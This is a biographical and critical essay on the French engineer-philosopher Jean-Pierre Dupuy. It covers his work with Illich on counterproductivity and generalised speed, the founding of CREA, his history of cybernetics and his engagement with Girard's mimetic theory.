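# Jean-Pierre Dupuy: from engineer to philosopher of catastrophe

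## Engineering training and the work with Ivan Illich, 1960–1976

Jean-Pierre Dupuy (born 20 February 1941) is a French engineer and philosopher who writes about how societies should think about disasters. He trained for the top ranks of France's state engineers, began in economics, and in the 1970s worked with Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society. In 1981–82 he and the writer Jean-Marie Domenach founded CREA, a philosophical research centre, at the École Polytechnique near Paris. He has taught at Stanford University in California since 1984. His best-known idea, "enlightened doomsaying" (*catastrophisme éclairé*), which he set out in a 2002 book, is to treat a future catastrophe as fated in order to prevent it. He has also held public roles in nuclear safety and new technology.

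### A state engineer's training

The École Polytechnique is a French state engineering school, strong in mathematics. It ranks its students, and their rank determines which of the state's corps they may join. These corps are permanent bodies of engineers who fill senior posts in the administration. The Corps des mines recruits from the top of the class and oversees industry and energy. Graduates who joined it could expect a secure career near the centre of the French state.

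According to his Stanford University faculty page, *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, Dupuy was admitted in July 1960 to both Polytechnique and the science side of the École Normale Supérieure. He then attended Polytechnique from 1960 to 1962 and the École des Mines in Paris from 1964 to 1966, according to the same page. Some reference works give 1965 as the year he graduated from Polytechnique, which conflicts with these dates.

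Raphaël Larrère, a friend of Dupuy's and a researcher at the French agronomy institute INRA, wrote in the preface to Dupuy's *Les savants croient-ils en leurs théories ?* (2000) that Dupuy entered Polytechnique "without having chosen it" and the Corps des mines because he had done too well what his teachers asked of him. His work there was administrative, and he found it absurd compared with the faith in science he had arrived with.

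He had meant to become a physicist. In the autobiographical essay *Pensar lo más cerca del apocalipsis*, Dupuy (2008) recalled a passion for the ideas of physics, above all for its paradoxes and the disputes over what its theories mean. The teaching at Polytechnique was a harsh disappointment because it dealt with formalism instead. He blames the school's ranking of students, the same competition that took him into the Corps des mines. In his view, answers to questions of meaning are always open to dispute and so cannot be used to rank students, whereas skill with equations gives an "objective" score. Answering a questionnaire in *Et l'Ouphipo fut*, Dupuy (2009) named this way of teaching science as his great regret.

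He turned to economics, which was at least called a science of man, and found the same thing there. He thought economists imitated the "hard" sciences to gain their respectability, so much so that a typical economics examination in a French engineering school contained hardly any ordinary words. He and Hubert Lévy-Lambert had published a textbook of this kind of economics in 1973, *Les Choix économiques dans l'entreprise et dans l'administration*, on economic choices in firms and public administration.

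Dupuy came to call himself a "defrocked" polytechnician, a word used for priests who have left their orders. He had abandoned the positivism of his school, roughly the belief that calculation can settle every question worth settling, but he kept its training. In the preface to Dupuy's lecture, Larrère remarks that Dupuy put an engineer's know-how at the service of his new cause, and teases him for apologising for his "impure origins". Dupuy's most famous work from the mid-1970s is a calculation, which supports Larrère's remark about his know-how.

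### The study of drug prescribing

In 1972 Dupuy and Philippe d'Iribarne set up CEREBE, a research centre on well-being, within the French national research organisation CNRS. Medical spending was an obvious subject for the centre. *La Santé coûte cher* (1973), a special issue of the French review *Projet*, put this spending at 9.3% of household consumption in 1969 and forecast a share of 11% to 12.3% by 1975, with growth of about 10% a year. Dupuy's article in the issue was about drugs in the doctor-patient relationship. The editors introduced that theme by observing that a medicine means much more to doctor and patient than its objective power to heal.

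*L'Invasion pharmaceutique* (1974), in which Dupuy, with Serge Karsenty, reported his team's research, took up the same question. It approached the runaway consumption of health care through the writing of prescriptions, and asked what part a prescription plays between doctor and patient, apart from whether the drug works. If a prescription also serves a social purpose in the consultation, the number of prescriptions can grow without a matching growth in disease or cures.

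The book also drew on statistics, including a result from L. Lebart of CREDOC, a French institute for research on consumption. People died younger in some French départements with few doctors, but the differences disappeared once Lebart corrected for alcoholism. The comparison suggests that having a few more doctors in one place than in another made little difference to how long people lived, but it is not evidence that doctors do harm.

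According to Dupuy, the book caused a scandal and won him a certain notoriety, which he enjoyed. It reached a second edition in 1977. The left-wing philosopher and journalist André Gorz read it sympathetically. His *Medicina, salud y sociedad* (1980), an essay he had written in 1974, comments on it alongside Illich's *Medical Nemesis*. Gorz concluded from both works that health depends mainly on how people live and work, and that medicine hides the social causes of illness by treating each case as a private accident.

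### Illich and Cuernavaca

Domenach, then editor of the review *Esprit*, introduced Dupuy to Illich. Illich was born in Vienna in 1926 and had studied crystallography, history and philosophy. He had worked in New York, run the Catholic university in Puerto Rico and crossed Latin America on foot. A former cleric, he had become one of the Church's fiercest critics. At Cuernavaca, about sixty kilometres south of Mexico City, he had founded CIDOC, a centre for the study of Latin American culture and the criticism of industrial society. He had already written on schools and transport and was turning to medicine, the subject of Dupuy's research.

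Dupuy travelled to Cuernavaca many times during the 1970s. The Swiss architect Jean Robert, who had moved to Mexico in 1972, described the routine to Escamilla and Rosales (2016) in *La proporción, la Encarnación e Iván, el terrible*. Dupuy worked with Illich on the French version of *Medical Nemesis* in the mornings and with Robert on their own book, *La Trahison de l'opulence* ("The Betrayal of Opulence"), in the afternoons. Dupuy and Robert finished the book in Paris and published it in 1976. Robert had so much material left over that Dupuy told him to write another book, then edited it for the publisher Seuil. *Le temps qu'on nous vole*, an attack on the "time-eating" society, was published in 1980.

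The French version of *Medical Nemesis* appeared in 1975. Dupuy has written that its third chapter, which contains the general theory of counterproductivity, is essentially his own. He is the only direct source for this claim. Robert's memory of the mornings is consistent with it, but Robert does not say who drafted what. The underlying idea is Illich's, and Dupuy credits him as its pioneer.

### Counterproductivity

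Counterproductivity is the thesis that institutions that grow beyond a certain size produce the opposite of their intended effect. On this view, medicine makes people ill, schools make them stupid, and transport immobilises them. The thesis rests on a step-by-step argument.

People can meet their needs themselves, alone or in small groups, as when they walk, nurse a cold or learn a trade by watching. They can also consume a service that an institution supplies. For travel, *Énergie et équité* (Illich, 1975) calls the first "transit", meaning movement by the body's own energy, and the second "transport", meaning movement by any other energy.

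Up to a point, a service such as motorized transport strengthens what people do for themselves. Illich had no objection to motors in themselves. He wanted them for the old and the sick, and he accepted lifts that haul cyclists uphill.

Past some threshold, the service begins to reshape its surroundings in ways that favor its use. Roads cut up the ground, shops and workplaces move apart, and people can no longer walk to work. Illich calls this a "radical monopoly", in which an industry displaces people's own ability to meet a need, whereas in an ordinary monopoly one brand displaces another. People must then buy the service to do what they once did without it, and their dependence becomes a reason to supply more. In the preface to Dupuy's lecture, Larrère adds that society then creates new institutions to repair the damage, and these erode people's autonomy further.

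Dupuy points out that the advice is conditional rather than moralising, at least to begin with. Beyond a certain threshold, anyone who wants to spend less time travelling should give up motor transport, and anyone who values health should avoid medicine. But he also grants that the thesis depends on how one defines the goods in question. If health means having working organs, more medicine may well improve it. Illich defined health as the capacity to face pain, illness and death by one's own powers, with the help of a culture that gives them meaning. Medicine that treats all three as technical problems can weaken that capacity even while the organs work well.

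Gorz gives two kinds of evidence about medicine. The first concerns direct harm. In a 1965 survey of a North Carolina hospital, 20% of patients had one or more accidents during their stay, and according to a later national survey, about 1.5 million Americans were hospitalized in 1970 because of drugs their doctors had prescribed. The second compares countries. Life expectancy was 69 years in Jamaica, which had 4.9 doctors per 10,000 people, and 70 in the United States, which had 15.6.

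Neither the numbers of people harmed nor the comparison between countries quite establishes the thesis. The numbers harmed mean little without the numbers helped, and the comparison suggests that the returns on extra medicine are very low but not negative. Counterproductivity in the strict sense requires a point beyond which more input reduces the total benefit, and someone has to show where that point lies. Illich conceded that theory could indicate only an order of magnitude for such limits, and left the rest to each community's politics. Transport looked more promising because its output is easy to measure.

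### Generalised speed

By Illich's figures, the average American spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and covered 10,000 kilometres. That is about 6 km/h, little faster than walking. Dupuy worked out the calculation more carefully for France.

Dupuy began with "generalised cost", which transport economists use to compare, for example, a car trip with a train trip. It is the money cost of the trip plus the travel time, converted into money at the traveller's hourly income. In an annex to Illich's book, under the Proustian title "À la recherche du temps gagné" ("In search of time gained"), Dupuy reversed the conversion and expressed each expense as the hours of work needed to earn it. Generalised speed is then the distance travelled divided by the sum of the travel time and this working time.

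The algebra is short. Let *v* be the speed on the road in kilometres per hour, *c* the cost per kilometre and *w* the hourly wage. One kilometre takes 1/*v* hours to drive and *c*/*w* hours to pay for, so

generalised speed = 1 / (1/*v* + *c*/*w*).

In an invented example, a driver earns €10 an hour and the car costs €0.25 a kilometre. Paying for each kilometre then takes 0.025 hours of work, or a minute and a half, however fast the car goes. The generalised speed is 22 km/h at a true speed of 50 km/h, and 29 km/h at a true speed of 100 km/h. Even if the car arrived instantly, its generalised speed would not exceed *w*/*c*, here 40 km/h, because the working time would remain.

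Dupuy's French figures come from a 38-page study that he and Y. Debouverie wrote at CEREBE in 1974, with data for 1967. On the cost side they counted the driving licence, the purchase of the car, tax, insurance, garage, fuel, tyres, repairs, parking, tolls and even fines. On the time side they estimated speeds separately for different kinds of trip and road, and added time lost in traffic jams, at the petrol pump and in hospital. They treated the bicycle on the same principle. The results, in km/h:

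| Driver | Bicycle | Citroën 2CV | Simca 1301 | Citroën DS 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager, Paris | 14 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Office worker, medium-sized town | 13 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Semi-skilled worker, medium-sized town | 13 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Farm worker, rural commune | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The bicycle ties with the two cheaper cars for the Paris manager and beats the car in every other comparison. A foreman in a medium-sized town who drove his Peugeot 404 15,500 kilometres a year spent 1,550 hours a year on it, more than four hours a day.

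Dupuy concluded that the faster a machine can go, the lower its generalised speed. That holds for the table, but the DS does badly there because it is expensive, and it does worst for the farm worker because his wage is low. As Héran (2014) points out in *Automobile versus bicyclette*, under the formula, driving faster always raises generalised speed if cost and wage are fixed, though by less and less. The calculation can therefore show that a car saves much less time than its owner believes, but it cannot by itself produce the downturn that counterproductivity requires.

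Debouverie and Dupuy published the figures in *Le Monde* in July 1974, with little commentary because they wanted to see how readers would react. Many wrote back that the sums must be wrong, because the car saved them a great deal of time every day and they could not do without it. In the annex, Dupuy partly agrees with them, since an employee cannot simply trade an hour at work for an hour on a bicycle, and a car really is quicker in towns laid out for cars. But he is making a comparison with a society free of those constraints.

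The first of two more serious objections is that people get standing, company and sometimes pleasure from work, so adding an hour of it to an hour in traffic overstates what the driver gives up for the car. If half of each working hour counts as a benefit, the effective speed of the driver at 50 km/h in the illustration rises from 22 to 31 km/h.

Dupuy had seen this, and he uses it to explain why nobody notices the problem. In the annex to Illich's book, he imagines a car that takes four hours of a person's day, three and a half spent earning the money to pay for it and half an hour on the road. A bicycle might take only three and a half hours, three spent cycling and half an hour earning the money. The cyclist would spend less time overall, yet people would find three hours of pedalling a day intolerable and would insist on living closer to work. Industrial transport hides the same burden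 by turning travel time into working time, which, as Dupuy later put it, we tacitly count as a benefit rather than a cost.

This is a persuasive explanation of why the burden goes unseen, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Dupuy has to hold that people are mistaken when they count work as a benefit, at least the part of it that pays for the commute. Yet even according to the annex, work provides social integration that travel lacks.

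The other objection is that the calculation holds trips fixed, although faster travel changes them. Crozet (2017) argues that greater speed gives people access to new places and different activities. Transport economists have made the same case for jobs, since a worker with a car can choose among more employers, and an employer among more workers. Dupuy replies that cars are partly responsible for the distances people have to travel. He blames land markets and the size of firms, among other things, for creating the modern city, rather than cars. In his account, cars make such a city bearable and so allow it to develop when it would otherwise have been stopped. Planners then measure how much people there will pay to save time, treat the result as a fact of human psychology, and build more roads because of it. Héran gives this argument some support. Faster travel has made trips longer but not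 more numerous, and people who live in dense centres can reach two or three times as many destinations in a given time as those on the outskirts, despite slow traffic.

The numbers themselves have aged badly. Héran notes that the CEREBE study took its costs per kilometre from a motoring magazine that assumed new cars, and he puts the true cost about a third lower. His own estimates, in km/h of generalised speed, are:

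| | 1967 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 14.4 | 22.6 |
| Bicycle | 12.2 | 13.0 |

On these averages the car was already slightly ahead in 1967 and far ahead by 2012, mostly because real hourly wages rose by about 150% while the cost per kilometre rose by about 30%. At the 2012 speed, the foreman's 15,500 kilometres would take some 690 hours a year, or under two hours a day. Héran's figures are hard to reconcile with two statements Dupuy made in the 2000s. In his 2002 book, Dupuy wrote that the situation was probably worse than when he first did the calculations, and in 2008 he still told readers that transport took more than a quarter of their waking lives.

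Héran still finds a threshold, but he bases it on harm to others, which the CEREBE study had left out as too hard to measure, instead of on the driver's own lost time. Noise, accidents, pollution and the space that traffic takes up all increase steeply at high speeds. When these harms are counted, the curve does turn down, and he puts the best speed for cars in towns at around 30 km/h. This is close to Illich's proposal to forbid cars in towns from going faster than a bicycle.

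By the middle of the decade Dupuy had reservations about Illich. He describes coming to philosophy through two breaks. The first, which he credits to Illich, was with technocracy. The second was with a certain irrationalism that he heard in Illich's rhetoric, which borrowed from Greek myth, but not in Illich's thought. He still wanted to know the mechanism by which institutions could defeat their own purposes when nobody had designed them to fail. In 1976, at the last of the Mexican gatherings, he met Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics, who convinced him that there was such a mechanism to be found.

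## The research centre CREA and the history of cybernetics

Cybernetics, the science of control and communication in machines and living things, took shape in the 1940s. At Cuernavaca, von Foerster, an American cybernetician from Vienna, listened to Illich's account of counterproductive institutions and replied that Illich was describing a loop, in which people react to the society they form and their reactions in turn shape that society. Dupuy later published the reply, and *Rencontre improbable entre von Foerster et Snowden* (Chavalarias, 2015) quotes it at length.

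Von Foerster called the ties between people "trivial" when they are so rigid that an observer who knows how the others behave learns little from watching one more person, as in a crowd where everyone copies everyone else. He conjectured that the more trivial the ties are, the more the society will seem to its members to move by itself, beyond their control. An outsider, however, can easily model and predict a society of copiers. *Estrangement of Meaning in a Wealth of Information* (Muniesa, 2025) compares a craft workshop with an assembly line. An engineer looking on can understand the assembly line more easily, but the work means less to the people doing it, a condition Dupuy calls "alienation".

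Dupuy thought Illich's work lacked this kind of mechanism. People can each act sensibly and together sustain an institution that none of them controls. In a town laid out for cars, for instance, each driver has good reason to drive, and by driving helps keep the town that way.

It is less clear whose idea the conjecture was. Muniesa found no direct statement of it in von Foerster's published work, which discusses how an experimenter can make an unpredictable machine predictable but does not discuss alienation. He concludes that the idea is entirely Dupuy's. In 1987 Dupuy, Moshe Koppel and the biophysicist Henri Atlan published it as a theorem in information theory. Even if the theorem follows from its definitions, someone still has to show that real societies fit them.

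### Self-organisation

On von Foerster's advice, Dupuy read and then met Atlan, who is also a Talmud scholar, and Francisco Varela, a Chilean neurophysiologist. Both worked on self-organisation in living things, in which order arises from the interaction of a system's parts, with no outside designer.

In an example from Chavalarias, two identical social networks, A and B, open on the same day with one user each. From time to time one user, picked at random from all the users, invites a newcomer, who always accepts. Suppose A's user sends the first invitation. A now has two of the three users, so the next invitation is twice as likely to come from A as from B.

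After two invitations, three results are equally likely: A has won both newcomers (with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3), B has won both, or each has won one. All possible splits remain equally likely however long the process runs. A's share fluctuates at first and then settles, with every final value between 0 and 100% equally likely. In the run that Chavalarias shows, it settled at around 80%. An analyst who arrived late would probably conclude that A was the better network, although the two are exactly alike.

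The example shows how a society can end up with a stable arrangement that nobody chose and that looks inevitable to the people living in it. Dupuy also needed to explain why an institution would defeat its own purpose, which the example cannot do because neither network is worse than the other. To explain that, the loop must also contain a harm that grows with use, such as the distances people have to travel, which grow as more people drive.

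The conjecture has some experimental support. In 2006 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song. The stronger this influence, the harder it was to predict which songs would become most popular in any one group. Ormerod and Glass reanalysed the data in 2010 and found that, under strong influence, the outcome could be predicted from a small early part of the download history. Chavalarias takes the two results together as confirmation. They support the claim that copying locks in an arbitrary result that an observer can soon predict. But an outsider, like the participants, could not have named the winners in advance, and neither result shows whether the participants felt powerless, as the term "alienation" was meant to suggest.

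### From Cerisy to CREA

Dupuy wanted to connect these ideas from biology with politics. In a passage that Larrère quotes in the preface to his lecture, Dupuy asks whether several kinds of autonomy could be linked. Illich defended the autonomy of individuals and small groups. The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis wanted a society that made its own laws, and Atlan and Varela studied the autonomy of living things. Dupuy also had in mind René Girard, who saw violence in human groups as autonomous.

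In the summer of 1981 Dupuy organised a conference at Cerisy, in Normandy, called "Self-organisation: from physics to politics". It continued at Stanford that September. He and Paul Dumouchel published the proceedings in 1983.

CREA grew out of this conference. According to Larrère, Dupuy founded it with Domenach and Dumouchel in 1981, but Dupuy has twice given the year as 1982. The founders may have agreed on the centre at the conference in 1981 and opened it the following year, though neither Larrère nor Dupuy says so.

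The encouragement came from Jean Ullmo, a philosopher of science who had taught Dupuy at the École Polytechnique. Trained as a physicist, Ullmo had turned to economics and introduced it at the school, while keeping a philosopher's distance from the subject. Dupuy (2013), in the interview *Je n'ai eu qu'un guide dans ma vie intellectuelle : ne pas m'ennuyer*, calls him his model. He also explains there that the school would accept a philosophy centre only if it kept something of the mathematical spirit. For Dupuy this meant understanding things by building models of them, as both economics and the sciences of the mind did. He regretted that the school had valued only skill with equations, and he returned to it with a philosophy centre built around formal models.

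CREA first stood for Centre de recherches sur l'épistémologie et l'autonomie (centre for research on epistemology and autonomy). In 1987 it became the Centre de recherche en épistémologie appliquée (centre for research in applied epistemology), keeping the same initials. Larrère admits that he could not work out how far the change was due to necessity, chance or opportunism. The centre's work also changed as specialists in cognitive science joined, many of them trained at American universities.

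Dupuy seems to have stopped directing the centre in about 1999. Larrère's preface to a January 2000 lecture describes him as director "until these last months". Dupuy's Stanford profile still lists him as director, but this is probably out of date, since the centre closed in December 2011, according to Wikipedia's *Centre de Recherche en Epistémologie Appliquée*.

### What the centre worked on

Until 1987 CREA had two programmes, one on self-organisation in living things and one on autonomy in social and political philosophy. Dupuy took part in both and tried, with difficulty, to bring them together. In a questionnaire of 2009, Dupuy lists the people whose company he valued there, by field:

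| Field | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Philosophy of mind and language | Pierre Jacob, Joëlle Proust, François Recanati |
| Cognitive science | Daniel Andler |
| Phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it | Jean Petitot, Francisco Varela |
| Economic theory and the economics of conventions | André Orléan, Olivier Favereau, Laurent Thévenot |
| Philosophy of rational choice | Pierre Livet, Philippe Mongin, Bernard Walliser |
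| Psychology of reasoning | Vittorio Girotto |
| Anthropology | Lucien Scubla, Mark Anspach, Dan Sperber, Scott Atran |
| English-language philosophical currents | Bernard Manin, Pasquale Pasquino, Monique Canto-Sperber |

One of the first public seminars was on formal models in social and political philosophy. Its members put Hobbes, Rousseau, Smith, Tocqueville, Marx, Walras and Keynes "into equations", as Dupuy jokes, to compare them. He thinks French philosophers prefer systems to models. A system is self-contained and one cannot compare it with another, whereas two models may turn out to share a structure.

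In this seminar Dupuy discovered the American philosopher John Rawls. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would occupy in it. This makes justice a problem of rational choice, which suited a group looking for formal models. Dupuy credits CREA with the first French research on the book and says this research led to its publication in French. Rawls also turned him towards moral philosophy. In 1992 he published *Le Sacrifice et l'Envie*, on liberalism and social justice, and he continued to work on Rawls until he broke with him in 2001.

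According to Dupuy, the economics of conventions began as a criticism of the foundations of economics, based on Girard's theory that people copy one another's desires. Standard theory assumes that individuals already know what they want and that prices coordinate them. Economists of conventions study the shared rules and expectations that people rely on in addition to prices, for instance when they judge the quality of a product or a worker.

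Dupuy could not get the psychologists of reasoning to work with the economists who studied rationality, although both groups were in the same building and studied much the same subject. In 2013 he said "What a waste!" about this missed collaboration.

### Was CREA the cradle of French cognitive science?

Dupuy also says that CREA was the cradle of cognitive science in France. Chamak (2004), in *Les sciences cognitives en France*, gives a different account of how the field acquired its institutions, which she reconstructs using reports written for the CNRS and the research ministry.

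In the 1970s the national computing institute, Inria, funded several meetings where computer scientists, psychologists and linguists worked on programs that could handle language. In 1981 people from these three disciplines founded Arc, France's first association for cognitive science. The CNRS began a programme in 1985 and developed six regional centres, whose coordinators came from the same disciplines. Dupuy names none of the six coordinators in his list of colleagues. In 1989 the ministry turned to the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, who put the brain at the centre of the field and left out artificial intelligence. The computer scientists protested, and by 1995 one of them, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, was running the joint programme of the ministry and the CNRS.

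Chamak doesn't mention CREA, and she cites Dupuy only once, for his book on the field's American origins. Her sources are reports about funding, and a small philosophy centre could have mattered a good deal while leaving little trace in them. Still, "cradle" is too strong. Dupuy himself had given an account much closer to Chamak's in his 2000 lecture, where he said that biologists and engineers had taken turns leading the field in France and had trampled on the human sciences as they fought.

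The claim is better supported for the philosophy of mind. Larrère, who did not share his friend's fascination with cognitive science, thought in 2000 that CREA was perhaps the main centre for it in France. Some CREA members later ran other institutions. Jacob belonged to CREA from 1988 to 1995 and then directed a CNRS unit that prepared for the creation of an institute of cognitive science in Lyon, according to Academia Europaea's *Pierre Jacob*. The French directory of research units, RNSR, lists him as director of the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris from 2002 to 2009, followed by Recanati.

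### Where the sciences of the mind came from

CREA's researchers also studied the history of their own ideas. In 1985 the centre devoted two issues of its journal to cybernetics and self-organisation, and Dupuy wrote a long study of the early cyberneticians for one of them. He expanded it into *Aux origines des sciences cognitives* (1994), which appeared in English as *The Mechanization of the Mind* (2000) and again as *On the Origins of Cognitive Science* (2009).

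His main source is the record of the Macy conferences, ten meetings that a medical foundation sponsored between 1946 and 1953. The first took place in March 1946 at the Beekman Hotel in New York. The mathematicians John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener attended, along with the neurologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. According to *The Mechanization of the Mind* (Dupuy, 2000), they hoped to build a science of mental behaviour.

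In the usual story, cognitive science began when people noticed that the brain resembles a computer. Dupuy argues that the computer came last. Havelange (1995), in *Article critique : Jean-Pierre Dupuy, Aux origines des sciences cognitives*, sets out his order of events:

1. In 1936 Alan Turing gave an exact definition of a mechanical procedure. His "machine" was a piece of mathematics, and one version of it could imitate any other machine of the same kind. Anyone who thinks of the mind as a capacity to model other things can take this universal machine as a model of the mind.
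2. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts described an idealised neuron that fires when it receives enough signals. If it has two inputs and needs both, it computes "and". If one is enough, it computes "or". Networks of such neurons can in principle do what Turing's machines do, so the brain itself could count as a logical machine.
3. Only then, in the later 1940s, did von Neumann set out the design of the modern computer, which stores its instructions in the same way as its data. McCulloch's neurons gave him the intermediate step he needed to get from the physical machine back to Turing's mathematical one.

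Dupuy says that the cyberneticians mechanised the mind rather than humanised the machine, because they started from the mind and looked for a mechanism that could account for it. In his lecture he adds that treating people as machines was nothing new, since Adam Smith had compared society to clockwork and Freud had drawn on hydraulics. The novelty was the type of machine, a procedure that calculates by fixed rules.

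In 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented his homeostat to a meeting of cyberneticians. When disturbed, the device changed its own internal settings at random until its key variables were back within limits. Its behaviour looked purposeful, although nothing inside it had a purpose or did any clever calculation, and several of the other cyberneticians thought there must be a trick. Dupuy dates the start of a second cybernetics to this meeting. Von Foerster later led this movement, and Atlan and Varela drew on it. Its members studied the behaviour that networks produce on their own, whereas the first cyberneticians had seen networks as devices that turn inputs into outputs for a task set in advance.

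In Dupuy's account, artificial intelligence and cognitive science both came out of the first cybernetics, but their founders refused to acknowledge this. McCulloch suffered most, since researchers who build artificial neural networks seldom mention him, although their work descends directly from his. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon dismissed the second cybernetics as a dead branch. Two psychologists opened the first American centre for cognitive studies at Harvard in 1960. Chamak traces this centre to cybernetics too, but she relies on Dupuy's book for this, so it is not independent support.

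In *Cybernetics is an antihumanism*, Dupuy (2018) argues, against Martin Heidegger, that cybernetics helped to dismantle the idea of the human subject as master of the world. Heidegger had seen cybernetics as the high point of the tradition that gives the subject this role.

### A productive failure

Dupuy judges that cybernetics failed. In his view, its founders had the formal tools to work with biologists, psychologists, phenomenologists and social scientists, but missed each opportunity. In an interview, he attributes this to their attitude. He says they saw the established disciplines as territory to conquer, hardly as partners, and tried to do interdisciplinary work on their own.

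Dupuy calls the result a "productive failure". A research programme fails in this sense when its leaders lose control of it, and the failure is productive if it leaves room for unplanned encounters. He thinks CREA was another, much smaller example. He had wanted more coherence there but was glad, looking back, that he had failed to impose it. He is harder on the Cerisy conference, which he thinks repeated the cyberneticians' mistake with a new general theory. Economists could fairly answer that they had long been studying spontaneous order. Self-organisation later flourished separately in theoretical biology, physics, economics and geography.

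The idea is attractive, but it would fit almost any programme that misses its goal and leaves some successors. Dupuy doesn't say how to tell whether the failure helped to produce them or whether they would have appeared anyway. He raises this doubt himself about self-organisation, and suspects that things would have gone much the same way without the general theory.

Havelange finds the book's historical analysis remarkably acute. She accepts that Dupuy dispelled a legend by moving the starting point back to the logic of the 1930s and restoring McCulloch to his place, but she objects to the philosophy he draws from this history.

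Havelange's first complaint is about formal models. Dupuy is drawn to systems that settle into a stable state of their own making, as the shares of the two social networks do, and he sees something like a mind at work in them. Havelange argues that the mathematics cannot show what makes such a state cognitive, because the same equations could describe something with no mind. In her view, the stable state matters only as part of an organism that continually produces its own material substance, which is what Varela and his colleague Humberto Maturana meant by "autopoiesis". A purely formal model leaves out this material process. Her argument seems right, and it is awkward for Dupuy because it draws on Varela, one of his own authorities.

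Havelange also thinks that Dupuy does away with the human subject. As she reconstructs his reasoning, societies and genes are not subjects, yet we can hardly help talking as if they were. So something can seem to be a subject without being one, and this may be true of human beings too. Havelange answers that subjectivity comes in degrees. A cell has a history and some form of cognition without being conscious, and a society can decline without having a will. The last step of the reasoning is also weak because some appearances can be false without all of them being false. Havelange adds that Dupuy is wrong to enlist Jacques Derrida, whose "deconstruction" was meant to open up the idea of the subject, not eliminate it.

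Finally, she disputes Dupuy's verdict that the cyberneticians failed. She argues that they appear to have won, since formal models dominate genetics and much of social science, and cognitive scientists routinely do without the subject. This is fair if success means the spread of ideas, but Dupuy was judging the cyberneticians by their hope of uniting the disciplines, and her examples do not show that they did so. She also suggests that Dupuy is disappointed because he senses that these ideas lead to despair, which is a guess about his state of mind.

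It is hard to tell whether Dupuy believed in a mind without a subject. Havelange quotes him calling the idea perhaps the most significant contribution of cybernetics to philosophy. Larrère, who knew him well, describes him as a dualist attached to the world of ideas and wonders how he can reconcile this with the materialism of cognitive science. In the lecture that follows Larrère's remarks, Dupuy explains the doctrine with evident interest but attributes it to others, and he warns that some of its proponents are rebuilding the human sciences in ignorance of all earlier thought. Larrère suspected that moral philosophy would eventually draw Dupuy away from cognitive science.

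## Stanford, René Girard and the turn to catastrophe

For most of his career, Dupuy has spent part of each year at Stanford, where he is a professor of French and, by courtesy, of political science. According to his faculty page, which dates from about 2022, he had taught there one quarter a year for 38 years, which implies a start around 1984. In a tribute to a colleague on the Book Haven blog, however, Dupuy wrote that he arrived in 1987. He may have come as a visitor before he took a regular post, but neither source explains the difference.

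His ties to Stanford are older than either date. He followed up the Cerisy conference with a symposium at Stanford, "Disorder and Order", on disciplines that study origins, from physics through anthropology to politics. Dupuy counts the symposium among the achievements he is proud of, along with the Institute for Interdisciplinary Studies, which he co-founded at Stanford in 1987. His recent teaching has been about disaster. Stanford lists his courses "Introduction to Apocalyptic Thinking" in 2022 and 2024 and "How to Think About Catastrophe" in 2025.

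René Girard (1923–2015), a literary critic from Avignon whose work Dupuy had discovered in the late 1970s, was also at Stanford. Imitatio, a foundation for Girard's ideas, opened in 2008 after conversations between Girard, the theologian Robert Hamerton-Kelly and the investor Peter Thiel. By then Dupuy had been writing about Girard for thirty years, and he became the foundation's director of research. Thiel funds Imitatio, which is a project of the Thiel Foundation, and according to Worldcrunch he had attended one of Girard's classes as a student. Dupuy and Thiel both spoke at Girard's memorial at Stanford, where Dupuy gave *A Tribute to René Girard* (2016).

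### Mimetic theory

Girard's mimetic theory holds that people do not know what to want, so they imitate someone they admire and want what that person seems to want. The two become rivals when only one of them can have it, as with a presidency or a research grant. As they fight, the rivals grow more alike, and their hostility spreads to others.

Eventually the crowd turns on a single victim, often an outsider, a disabled person or a king, and kills or expels him. Peace returns because everyone is now on the same side. The crowd believes the victim was guilty, so it holds him responsible for both the crisis and the calm that followed. Someone with so much power to harm and help seems like a god. Girard traces the sacred to this mistake and reads myths as accounts of persecution from the persecutors' point of view.

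In the Gospels, by contrast, the victim is innocent. Girard thinks that once people understand this, killing a scapegoat no longer unites them for long. Modern societies have lost an old way of limiting violence, and they must either give up violence or go on making victims without the excuse of ignorance.

The theory is hard to test. As Book Haven notes, Girard treats the lack of evidence for a scapegoating as a sign that it happened, since people who scapegoat never know they are doing it. Dupuy answers those who find the theory too simple by comparing Girard to Einstein, who replaced Newton's force of gravity with the geometry of space and time. But astronomers could check Einstein's theory, and its simplicity alone did not persuade them.

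Girard's theory can also be applied to markets, without relying on its account of ancient murders. A buyer who cannot tell what a share is worth may look at what others will pay for it, and want it because they do. The price then depends on each person's view of the others, and it can collapse as soon as that view changes. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a talk he gave at Stanford in 2005, Dupuy adds that nobody can accurately announce the date of the crash, because people who believed the announcement would sell at once and the crash would come early.

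In his 2008 essay, Dupuy feared a similar panic over oil, with rising prices setting countries fighting for the last reserves. Yet by his figures, humanity could burn no more than a third of the known fossil carbon over two centuries if it was to avoid 3°C of warming. He concluded that the world had three times too much fuel, but that prices did not reflect this excess because they responded only to scarcity.

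### Where Illich and Girard disagree

Dupuy calls Illich and Girard his two masters, though for a long time he thought their messages contradicted each other. Both men thought that modern history was heading for either a new Eden or self-destruction, and that only religious language could describe the force behind it. Both also traced the modern world to a corrupted Christianity. They disagreed about which religious language to use. Illich, the former cleric, drew on Greek myth, in which the goddess Nemesis punishes those who overstep sacred limits, while Girard, the theorist of the sacred, drew on the Gospels, in which the violence comes from people.

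Dupuy came to see Illich and Girard as complementary, but he sides with Girard on the question of sacred limits. He thinks people have no such limits to respect, only the ones they set themselves, and that an ecological disaster would not be a punishment from nature or God. He keeps Illich's idea that people can do great harm without intending to.

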